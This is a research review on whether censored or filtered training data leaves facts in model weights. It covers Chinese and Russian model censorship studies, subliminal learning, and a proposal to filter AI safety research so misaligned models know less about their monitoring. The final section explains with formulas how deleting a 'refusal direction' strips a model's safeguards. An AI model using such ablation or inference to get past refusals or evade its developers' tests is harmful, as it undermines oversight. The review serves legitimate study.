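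In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. The descriptions were more improbable for events after 1930 than for earlier ones, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the improbability levelled off.

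In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model about half that size, on text from 1700 to 1913. They asked it and four other historical models, including talkie, to explain 1,744 events and give the year of each. On events after its own cut-off date, no model got both the year and the explanation right more than 0.1% of the time. The best score for the explanation alone was 0.9%.

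Those scores are weaker evidence against the third view than they appear. Nothing printed by 1913 determines that the United States would pass a Civil Rights Act in 1964, so no model could have inferred the year. The models were also weak. Talkie got 34.5% of the events before its own cut-off fully right and TypewriterLM got 6.2%, so both had little recalled knowledge to reason from.

Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's apparent knowledge of the Civil Rights Act and the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 to misdated books. Their library source listed some journals under the year the series began, so later volumes passed the date filter. Talkie's answers included Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany for a similar reason. Levine and colleagues add that modern software for transcribing old pages sometimes inserts modern facts into the text. These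 leaks can be very uneven. Although some facts about the 1940s had leaked into talkie's training data, its answers called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

A correct answer about an arbitrary detail, such as the name of a future president, is good evidence of a leak. Correctly stating a law of physics is weaker evidence, because the model might have worked it out.

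### Rediscovering physics

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. This is a fairer test of inference than asking for dates. Einstein had little more evidence than was already in print, so a model that fails more likely lacks ability than information.

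Nobody has passed the test yet. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature*, describes an attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla with a model trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons, but it mostly failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics without connecting the observations.

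Even the answer about pulses may not be a discovery. Physicists were writing about packets of light within a few years of 1900, and the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard version of Hla's GPT-1900 includes some data from after that year. The model described on the card has only 3.3 billion parameters, so its failures are also weak evidence about large models.

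Talkie had some success with computer programs, which didn't exist when its training text was written. Given a few example programs in Python and 100 attempts at each problem, it and smaller models of the same kind solved a small share of a standard test. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues found that performance on this test improves slowly but steadily with scale.

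A model can also miss a law even when its data contain everything needed to find it. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model learned something from them but produced a different wrong law for each system. Mutual information therefore sets only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and a model may fall far short of it.

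Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models will always fall short in cases like general relativity. In Zahavy's account, models are good at finding patterns in plentiful data and increasingly good at deriving results from given premises. But Einstein had few observations to generalise from and had to invent new premises, which Zahavy considers language models structurally incapable of doing.

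Recovering a filtered fact rarely takes such a leap, however. A model can infer a famine from census figures without a new concept, because its training text describes other famines. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance but pointed out that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. This may be the more relevant achievement, because the third view also requires a model to combine what is already in the text.

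### Traits hidden in numbers

The traces so far have all been ones that a careful reader could recognise. Alex Cloud and colleagues found another kind, which they call subliminal learning. According to their abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025), they had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a liking for owls, write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait, even when they had filtered out any reference to it. The same happened with computer code.

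The information limit still holds here. The teacher's weights produced the numbers, so the numbers can carry information about those weights that no human reader would notice. The effect disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, which suggests that the student was learning something specific to the teacher's weights rather than information that any model could extract from the numbers.

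Cloud and colleagues showed this for behavioural traits, not for facts. Many small changes to the weights might produce a general tendency such as a liking for owls, whereas a date is either right or wrong. Researchers could test whether facts transfer by teaching a model an invented date, training a copy of the original model on numbers the taught model generates, and then asking the copy for the date.

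If facts can pass between models this way, the risk depends on how the developer suppressed them. A developer who pretrains a new model on filtered text and then fine-tunes it on another company's output would probably be safe, because the two models have different bases. The risk would be higher for a developer who erases a fact from a finished model and then trains that model on text generated by the original.

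### Filtering anyway

Filtering may seem pointless if capable models can infer what was removed. One proposal would remove AI safety research from training text, so that a model with harmful aims would know less about how developers test and monitor it. An objection to this proposal is that a superintelligent system would work out the missing information.

Supporters of the proposal can grant that a capable model might work out what was left out. Nobody knows whether it could infer enough to matter, and it would be surprising if the filter made no difference. The drawbacks also look small, since the material is a tiny part of any corpus and most of it comes from a few websites. One rough guess is that removing two discussion forums and the machine learning section of a preprint archive would eliminate about 80% of it. If developers later want a model's help with safety research, they can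 first check that it is safe and then fine-tune it on the missing papers.

The information limit makes this reply stronger for some facts than for others. A model could probably infer that it is a computer program in training and that its developers test it, because so much other text suggests both. The exact questions in an unpublished safety test are more like the name of the official in the famine, and a model that has never seen them can guess only their general type. Filtering is therefore most useful for specific details that a developer could have chosen differently.

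Filtering could still make developers overconfident. If it removes 80% of the material, the model can learn directly from the remaining 20%, without having to infer anything. A developer who assumed that the model knew nothing about a test, and so dropped other precautions, might be worse off than one who had never filtered.

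## Whether censored national models lack the facts or withhold them

Chinese and Russian companies build language models under governments that restrict what people may publish, so their models are examples of suppression outside the laboratory. If a Chinese model refuses a question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or answers it wrongly, the cause could be post-training or a filter on the company's service. The training corpus could also lack the facts because people deleted them from the Chinese internet, or never posted them, before anyone collected the text. Or state media could make up so much of the corpus that the model learned the official account best.

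Each cause predicts something different about a base model (one that has had no post-training), about other languages and about downloaded copies.

| Cause | Base model | Other languages | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | States the fact | Block is weaker where the company trained it less | Block remains |
| Censored corpus | Lacks the fact | Fact is missing unless text in some language states it | Fact is still missing |
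| State media in the corpus | Already leans towards the official account | Lean is strongest in the language of the state media | Lean remains |
| Filter on the service | States the fact | Depends on which languages the filter checks | Block disappears |

A model would lack a fact only if its training corpus were censored, and even then it could learn the fact from text in another language. Chinese developers also train on English text, which describes the killings of 1989 in detail.

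### What the Chinese rules cover

The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the government issued in the summer of 2023. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before opening the service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to the think tank CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

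The Measures also make companies responsible for using lawful training data and for preventing illegal content by screening it and retraining the model. During an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages. It said other companies had improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive content.

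The rules therefore give companies reasons to act on the corpus, the model and the service. But the regulator's audits of language models, as Pan and Xu describe them, focus on whether a model responds appropriately to politically sensitive questions. A company can pass these audits without removing anything from the weights, and changing a finished model's answers costs far less than cleaning a corpus and pretraining again. This is a reason to expect, even before looking at any model, that censored models withhold facts rather than lack them.

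### 145 political questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before blocking the whole site in 2015. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, or fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot. To count refusals, they searched short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", a method that agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time.

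When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Even after excluding refusals, Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models generally gave shorter answers.

Differences in accuracy were less consistent. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the main point, for instance that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6–10% for the American models. BaiChuan's rate may be low partly because it seldom answered.

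The wrong answers took several forms. One Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China described him that way. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet according to law. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

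The first two are recognisable official positions, and a model can learn those from post-training or state media. But no approved narrative describes Liu as a Japanese scientist, so that answer looks like confabulation. Pan and Xu count such answers as a sign of censorship, though they acknowledge that sparse training data could also produce them.

### Why the language gap settles less than it seems to

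Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English to see whether Chinese training text explained their results. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. They conclude that training text can't account for that whole gap.

Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and English covers only refusals. It is convincing for those but provides little evidence about missing facts. A model that has never read about an event is more likely to make something up than to refuse to answer, so refusals are not good evidence of a censored corpus. Comparing wrong answers in the two languages would be more informative, though still not decisive, because a model can learn a fact from English text and then state it in Chinese.

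A second check does more to rule out general weakness. The 145 questions included 30 on subjects that Chinese people can discuss fairly openly. On these, the Chinese models refused much less often than on the other questions, and their answers were about as long as the American models' answers. If the Chinese models had been worse at Chinese politics, or if Chinese users had wanted brief answers, the same gap should have appeared on these 30 questions.

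ChatGLM refused least of the four and was the only one tested in a version that predated the Interim Measures. This is consistent with regulation causing refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might explain the difference.

The researchers reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so their figures reflect both what the models had learned and any filters the companies had added. Some of the blocking clearly came from outside the models. On Ernie Bot, certain questions led to a suggestion to change the subject, and then the whole conversation disappeared from the user's history. DeepSeek probably had information about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall but refused to give travel advice about it, possibly because inscriptions praising Mao Zedong stand nearby.

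### Models that share a corpus

A better test compares models that share pretraining text but differ in later training, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which were built on the same base model. Naseh and colleagues gathered 10,030 English questions that R1 refused or answered with a stock patriotic statement, excluding any that other companies' models treated as unsafe. When they asked V3 the same questions through a Microsoft service, it evaded only 13.4% of them.

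The comparison favours V3 because the researchers chose questions that R1 had failed. But they also wrote a new set, with 30 questions in each of 96 categories, and in 86 of those categories R1 gave evasive answers to more than 90% of the questions. The choice of questions therefore can't explain most of the gap, and neither can the training corpus, which both models share. The most likely cause is their different post-training.

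DeepSeek had also used about 800,000 samples to train six smaller models to imitate R1, four based on Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. These dodged at most 0.3% of the questions. R1's censorship therefore barely passed to them, although *Bilingual Bias*, a study of answers about Taiwan discussed below, cites the work by Naseh and colleagues as evidence that it passes to models trained on R1. The Qwen results show that a model pretrained by a Chinese company can answer such questions. They don't show that the Qwen models held the facts, because Naseh and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were right.

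A developer can pass censorship from one model to another with very little training. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 of those answers, the model dodged 95.5% of 200 new questions on Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science held up. With ten, it dodged 82%, or 98.5% when the researchers replaced each stock answer with the same refusal. The model also began to dodge questions on other sensitive subjects. Thirty examples seem unlikely to have erased what the model had learned about Taiwan from a whole corpus, but the study didn't test for that.

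How often R1 dodges a question depends on the language, as would be expected if post-training caused the dodging. On translations of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions, R1 dodged 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They suggest that DeepSeek put less effort into censorship training in Korean and Farsi. The same weights produced all these responses, so a missing fact would not explain why R1 attempts to answer a question in Farsi but not in Chinese.

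Direct comparisons with a base model are rarer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a method for finding unusual behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. The researchers train a reference model to copy a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then search for prompts on which the two still differ. The internal activity of the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 diverged on prompts about subjects sensitive in China. Post-training would produce such a difference, but the researchers don't claim that Alibaba caused it deliberately, and the difference doesn't show whether the base model knows the facts.

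### Downloaded copies and blocked requests

Downloaded models such as R1 still don't answer freely, so filters on the companies' services cannot explain all of the censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared requests that were identical except for where the activity took place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or fictional country, and the gap also appeared among open-weight models.

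The refusals depended more on whether a request could bring people together than on whether it criticised the government. Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people more often, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the authorities. Helping to organise a rally doesn't require any suppressed fact, so gaps in the training data can't explain this pattern. However, the study could not tell whether the refusals came from the models' weights or from separate filters. When the requests were in Chinese, the models refused less often and changed the subject more often.

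In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), questions about Taiwan were sent to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max through an online service. Some sensitive ones produced an HTTP 400 error, the code a server returns when it rejects a request. The paper interprets this as a sign that a filter intercepted the questions before they reached the model. If so, the errors don't show what Qwen3 Max knows.

### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

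R1's written reasoning lets researchers look for things that appear there but not in the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, collected 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had suppressed. They asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's own interface, to comment on each one. Twelve requests produced an error message or an empty reply. For the rest they calculated

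relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

The score was 0 for 72 of the 646 topics (11.1%), meaning that the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none. This never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. Topics about the legal system, politics and history had the highest rates of censorship.

If R1's reasoning states a fact that its answer omits, the model had the fact available and withheld it. But the relevance score only counts words from the question, and a model can repeat the name of a protest without knowing what happened there. The 72 cases therefore show that R1 could stay on the subject while reasoning and then leave it in its answer, but not how many facts it withheld.

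Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have answered without suppression. They pasted R1's reasoning into V3 and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "data" often appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's, which the researchers interpret as a sign that R1 tends to suppress the language of accountability. But "review", "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the most common missing words. V3 may sometimes have been giving feedback on the pasted text instead of answering the original question, so the missing words are weak evidence of censorship.

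The low rate of outright blocking contrasts with Naseh and colleagues' results, in which R1 skipped its reasoning and evaded nearly every question. One possible explanation is that many of the 646 topics were milder, covering subjects such as business and the environment. This seems likelier than Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that the earlier study tested the smaller imitation models, which might be stricter, because those models hardly evaded questions at all. The two studies also measure censorship differently. Naseh and colleagues' definition includes a patriotic statement that mentions Taiwan, but the same statement would have passed Qiu and colleagues' test because it repeats a word from the topic. Lin adds that when only part of a question is sensitive, R1 may stop reasoning step by step once it reaches that part.

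### How far Chinese models differ

Chinese models now behave differently from one another, and may always have. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports tests in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in five languages. Vals AI scored each answer from −1 to +1 by how far it agreed with official Chinese positions or favoured the government.

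GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from a Chinese developer, answered that China violates human rights and that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions. Counting refusals, Pan and Xu's clearest measure, would now miss much of the censorship.

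Censorship of the Chinese internet alone doesn't easily explain these differences, since every Chinese developer draws on it. The companies may have chosen different corpora as well as different post-training, but a model that readily describes human rights violations has evidently learned about them from some of its training data.

Telling a model that it was working for a company in the United States generally made its answers less favourable to China. This instruction contains no information about Chinese politics, so any fact the model then adds must come from elsewhere, and the simplest explanation is that it comes from its weights. Running Chinese models inside coding-agent software also typically reduced refusals and support for official positions. But Vals AI's score mixes facts with opinions, so a model can score as more critical without stating any new facts.

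Ozerov also found that forcing models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially. Models given that format reasoned more often about which answer was expected. A multiple-choice test could therefore mismeasure both the facts a model has learned and the answers it would give an ordinary user.

### An encyclopedia with missing pages

These comparisons suggest that post-training and filters do most of the visible blocking, but censorship also affects the training corpus. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, a similar site that operates inside China. In 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Its editors must register their real names, and the site reviews every edit before publication. It accepts only government media as sources on political figures and other sensitive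 subjects.

Baidu Baike had no page on the 1989 crackdown, on the Democracy Wall movement or on the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create one for Wu'erkaixi, a leader of the 1989 protests, they got an automatic error. Facts are therefore missing from a site whose size makes it attractive to anyone collecting Chinese text.

To measure the effect on software, Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. They compared embeddings that other researchers had trained on each site with the same algorithm. For a word t, a set of positive words A and a set of negative words B, they calculated

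s(t, A, B) = mean cos(t, a) − mean cos(t, b)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers, and the means are taken over all a in A and b in B. A higher score means that t is closer to the positive words. Yang and Roberts used two sets of positive and negative words. One reflected Chinese propaganda, contrasting words for stability and prosperity with words for chaos and decline, and the other was a general list of praise and criticism. The table shows the difference between the two sites in standard deviations, and a negative number means that Baidu Baike was less favourable.

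| Subject | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Dissidents and other denounced figures | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of these results show a change of tone. The last row is the exception, because Baidu Baike should have been more negative about dissidents on both lists. Yang and Roberts think the encyclopedia contained too little text about them for the embeddings to learn much. Of the 18 people in this group, 12 had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia was much smaller.

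Yang and Roberts's comparison of embeddings trained on two online encyclopedias is the best evidence that censorship leaves facts out of training text, but it doesn't show that a modern Chinese model lacks those facts. Embeddings can't generate statements of fact, and each set was trained on a single site. The comparison also can't separate the effects of censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. Casademunt and colleagues recovered facts about censored subjects from Qwen and DeepSeek models, and those facts must have come from text that a site like Baidu Baike would not have published.

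Censored text may affect even models whose developers have no wish to censor. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which Western models avoided subjects that China bans when the question was in simplified Chinese characters, which are used on the mainland. They didn't avoid them when it was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Western company has little reason to train a model differently for the two scripts, so the difference more likely comes from the text written in each. The models didn't lack the facts, since they could discuss the same subjects in traditional characters.

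### State media in the training text

A government can also shape a corpus by adding to it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that matched Chinese state media. For comparison, they used newspaper articles that followed government scripts and articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

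Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the internet, so a developer who blocked the official sites would still collect most of this text.

The training data of commercial models evidently included state media text as well. Given the first half of a 20-word phrase typical of state media, versions of GPT and Claude completed it correctly 3% to almost 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX.

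Waight and colleagues tested the effect of government-scripted news by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an American open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers about China were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two copies' answers also became more favourable, but less so. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy, not an autocracy, while the copy trained on web pages answered that it is an autocratic state.

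The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer written characters with it. Commercial models had the same pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in both languages, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government 75% of the time. The judges showed no preference on questions that weren't about China. The researchers then compared models' answers across 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English.

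These results show that the models' tone changed and, in answers like the one about democracy, that the models arguably learned a falsehood. They don't show that the models lack facts, because Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not whether a model could still describe an event that state media leave out. Adding articles to a corpus doesn't remove the other accounts from it, and the models answered the same questions less favourably in English.

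Deliberately planting false stories seems to work less well so far. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested the claim that Russian sites were flooding the internet with falsehoods so that chatbots would repeat them. Only 5% of the chatbots' responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. According to the study, it is more likely that chatbots pick up such stories where reliable sources have published little. If that is right, a state that deletes true accounts of an event also makes its own version easier for chatbots to learn.

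### Russian models

Russian models help show whether any of this is specific to China. Noels and colleagues analysed more than 156,000 descriptions of political figures that 14 models generated in up to six languages. The two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often about people born in Russia, and both had very high refusal rates in Russian. A wish to control a Russian audience doesn't explain why YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish.

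The researchers tried to distinguish refusals inserted by filters from those produced by post-training by looking at their wording. If an identical refusal appeared many times in reply to different questions, they assumed that a filter had inserted it. They attributed refusals with varied wording to the model itself. GigaChat and YandexGPT produced both kinds. The method is approximate, since post-training can also teach a model to repeat one sentence, as R1 does, and a model may decline to answer because it doesn't recognise a name.

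In May 2024, Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's presidential Human Rights Council, expressed surprise that two Russian chatbots, one of them Yandex's Alice, refused to discuss the killing of civilians in Bucha or the status of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. He noted that ChatGPT did answer, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024).

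Crude filters can block the official line along with other content. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) tested the Russian image generator Kandinsky with prompts about the war in Ukraine and found that it blocked 49% of them. The blocked prompts included requests for pictures of Russian troops "liberating" cities, the Kremlin's term for capturing them.

By January 2026, Alice was saying more about the war in Ukraine. Euronews (2026) reported that the research project Policy Genome had tested six chatbots on seven false or misleading claims about the war in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's position in six of its seven answers, according to Res Publica, and among other things said that the Bucha massacre was staged. In English, it mostly refused to answer. The test was small and doesn't show whether the Russian answers came from post-training, state media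 in the training data or pages that Alice had looked up.

Ihor Samokhodskyi, who founded Policy Genome, recorded Alice giving an accurate answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. The system behind Alice could therefore give the true account, but something then removed it.

In a separate comparison of chatbots by Russia Matters, Alice responded to one question about the war by saying it was best to remain silent. When pressed, it answered "Russia". If Alice didn't find that answer online, then pressing it recovered the answer from the model with almost no effort.

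## What a model says once its refusal mechanism is removed

Anyone who has a model's weights can find the part of its internal activity associated with refusing, delete it while the model runs, and read the answer it gives instead. If that answer contains a suppressed fact that the model is very unlikely to have produced by guessing, the fact was in the weights.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents every token it reads as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction in this space largely governs whether a chat model refuses. They averaged the internal activity, h, over two kinds of prompt and took the difference:

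r = (average h on harmful instructions) − (average h on harmless instructions)

Dividing r by its own length gives v, which points the same way and has length 1. To delete the direction, they subtracted the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The researchers removed the direction at every layer and token while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of these instructions, but they refused far fewer with the direction removed. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless instructions.

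Two dimensions are enough to show what the deletion does. Suppose h averages (5, 3) on harmful prompts and (1, 0) on harmless ones. Then r = (4, 3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). If a new question produces h = (7, 4), then h·v = 7 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 8, and

h′ = (7, 4) − 8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8)

The result has no component along v, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Its component at right angles to v is unchanged, so anything the model encodes there survives, but information along v is lost. For example, a second question that produced (3, 1) would also end up at (0.6, −0.8), and those two numbers would no longer distinguish the two questions.

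Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 kinds of refusal have different directions. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model can't do. Some components of refusal remained after deletion. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two other findings, that families of directions can each control refusal and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

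### What the deletion can prove

Deleting a direction is useful evidence because it adds no facts to the model. Researchers compute v from questions, not answers, and subtract the same v whatever the question. A single list of 4,096 numbers, used for questions about Tiananmen, Tibet and Falun Gong, can't supply the name of a manifesto or the date of a massacre. If a model states specific, correct details only after the deletion, its weights already held them and its training had masked them. In the study by Casademunt and colleagues, Qwen3-32B stated such details only after its refusal direction was deleted.

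A wrong answer after the deletion is much weaker evidence than a right one. The fact may be missing, but the researchers may also have deleted the wrong direction, left another block in place or damaged the activity the model needs to recall the fact. A right answer counts as evidence only if the model wasn't already giving it before the deletion.

### Four models without their political direction

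Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, applied the method to political censorship. The study covers nine open-weight models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Eight are Chinese: four Qwen models, two from Zhipu, MiniCPM4.1 from OpenBMB, and a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The ninth, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, is a Western comparison.

Frank divides censorship into three stages. The model detects that a question concerns a sensitive subject, a learned rule routes the question to a policy such as refusing or following the official line, and the model generates text to match. On this account, post-training installs the routing and leaves the facts in place. One piece of evidence is that Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, seems to detect sensitive subjects without having learned a rule about them. Its internal activity distinguished sensitive questions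 from others, yet it refused none of the sensitive ones in English and only 6.2% in Chinese.

Frank found a direction to delete by comparing 24 questions on subjects sensitive in China with 24 matched questions on other subjects. The questions were grouped by subject, so the result isn't quite a refusal direction and may also carry information that the model needs to identify the subject. Other work groups prompts by the model's behaviour. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, compares prompts that a model refused with prompts it didn't.

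Frank deleted this political direction from four models and reports that three of them (GLM-4-9B, the R1 imitation and Phi-4-mini) then gave accurate answers. For comparison, Frank also tested the same three models after deleting a safety direction, which was computed from harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how human coders classified 32 answers in each condition.

| Answer | Nothing deleted | Political direction deleted | Safety direction deleted |
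|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |

These numbers don't support the headline. Accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1%, a difference of two answers out of 32, which could easily be chance. Counting partly factual answers too, deleting the political direction raised the total from 20 to 24, but deleting the safety direction raised it to 25. The three models mostly answered truthfully with or without the political direction.

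They also had few refusals to remove. Of 48 prompts, GLM-4-9B refused five, Phi-4-mini three and the R1 imitation two. Frank tested three irrelevant directions as controls (sentiment, formality and a random one). In the R1 imitation, the largest change from any of them was 4.2 percentage points, as large as the model's entire refusal rate. The controls are much more convincing for Qwen3-8B, which refused 23.6% of its prompts, because none of them changed that rate by more than 2.8 points.

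The effect of deleting a direction also depends on the questions used to compute it. Deleting a direction computed only from Tiananmen questions cut Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. Deleting one computed from questions on eight subjects cut its refusals on a broader set only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. So even one model may have no single political direction to delete. Frank's direction from Qwen3-8B also did not carry over to GLM-4-9B. It was almost exactly at right angles to GLM-4-9B's own direction, and deleting it reduced that model's refusals only from five to four.

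### Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen

Qwen3-8B is the most censored of the four models. With the political direction removed, it stopped refusing but hardly ever answered truthfully. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao Zedong briefly invited criticism of the Communist Party. The percentages below come from 96 answers with the political direction removed and 48 with the safety direction removed.

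| Answer | Political direction deleted | Safety direction deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasive | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Frank puts the rate of confabulation at 72% and describes it as answers that substitute a wrong event or date. Those two categories make up only about 59% of answers. The rest of the 72% is generic filler that lost the topic altogether, which is a failure but not a confident false answer. Even with the lower rate of confabulation, only one answer in 96 was accurate.

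In Frank's reading, the direction that marks a question as sensitive in Qwen3-8B also helps to encode facts, such as that Tiananmen is in China and that the protests took place in 1989, so removing the direction removes those facts too. The two-dimensional example shows how this could happen. If the difference between Tiananmen and Pearl Harbor lies partly along v, removing v brings the two closer together.

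The other reading is that the intervention was too blunt. Frank used a version of the formula with an adjustable strength, α:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

A strength of 1 deletes the direction exactly. Frank used strengths from 2 to 20, which reverse the component along v instead of removing it. In the example, where h had a component of 8 along v, strength 1 makes it 0, strength 2 makes it −8, and strength 8 makes it −56. In the main experiment, most refusals persisted at strength 2 and disappeared at 8, and the text began to lose coherence at 20. A model pushed that far may be in a state unlike any that arose in training, in which case its wrong answers would be weak evidence about how it stores facts. Such strengths may have been needed because Frank changed only one layer at a time, so later layers could restore what an exact deletion had removed.

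Deleting the safety direction produced no wrong events, which is some evidence that bluntness isn't the whole explanation. But the size of the change depends on h·v as well as on α. Political questions have a large component along the political direction, more or less by construction, and may have a small one along the safety direction, so the same strength could have made a much smaller change. Deleting the safety direction also recovered very little. Frank writes that it lifted political censorship in Qwen3-8B, but 35% of the resulting answers were refusals, 23% were evasive and none was fully accurate.

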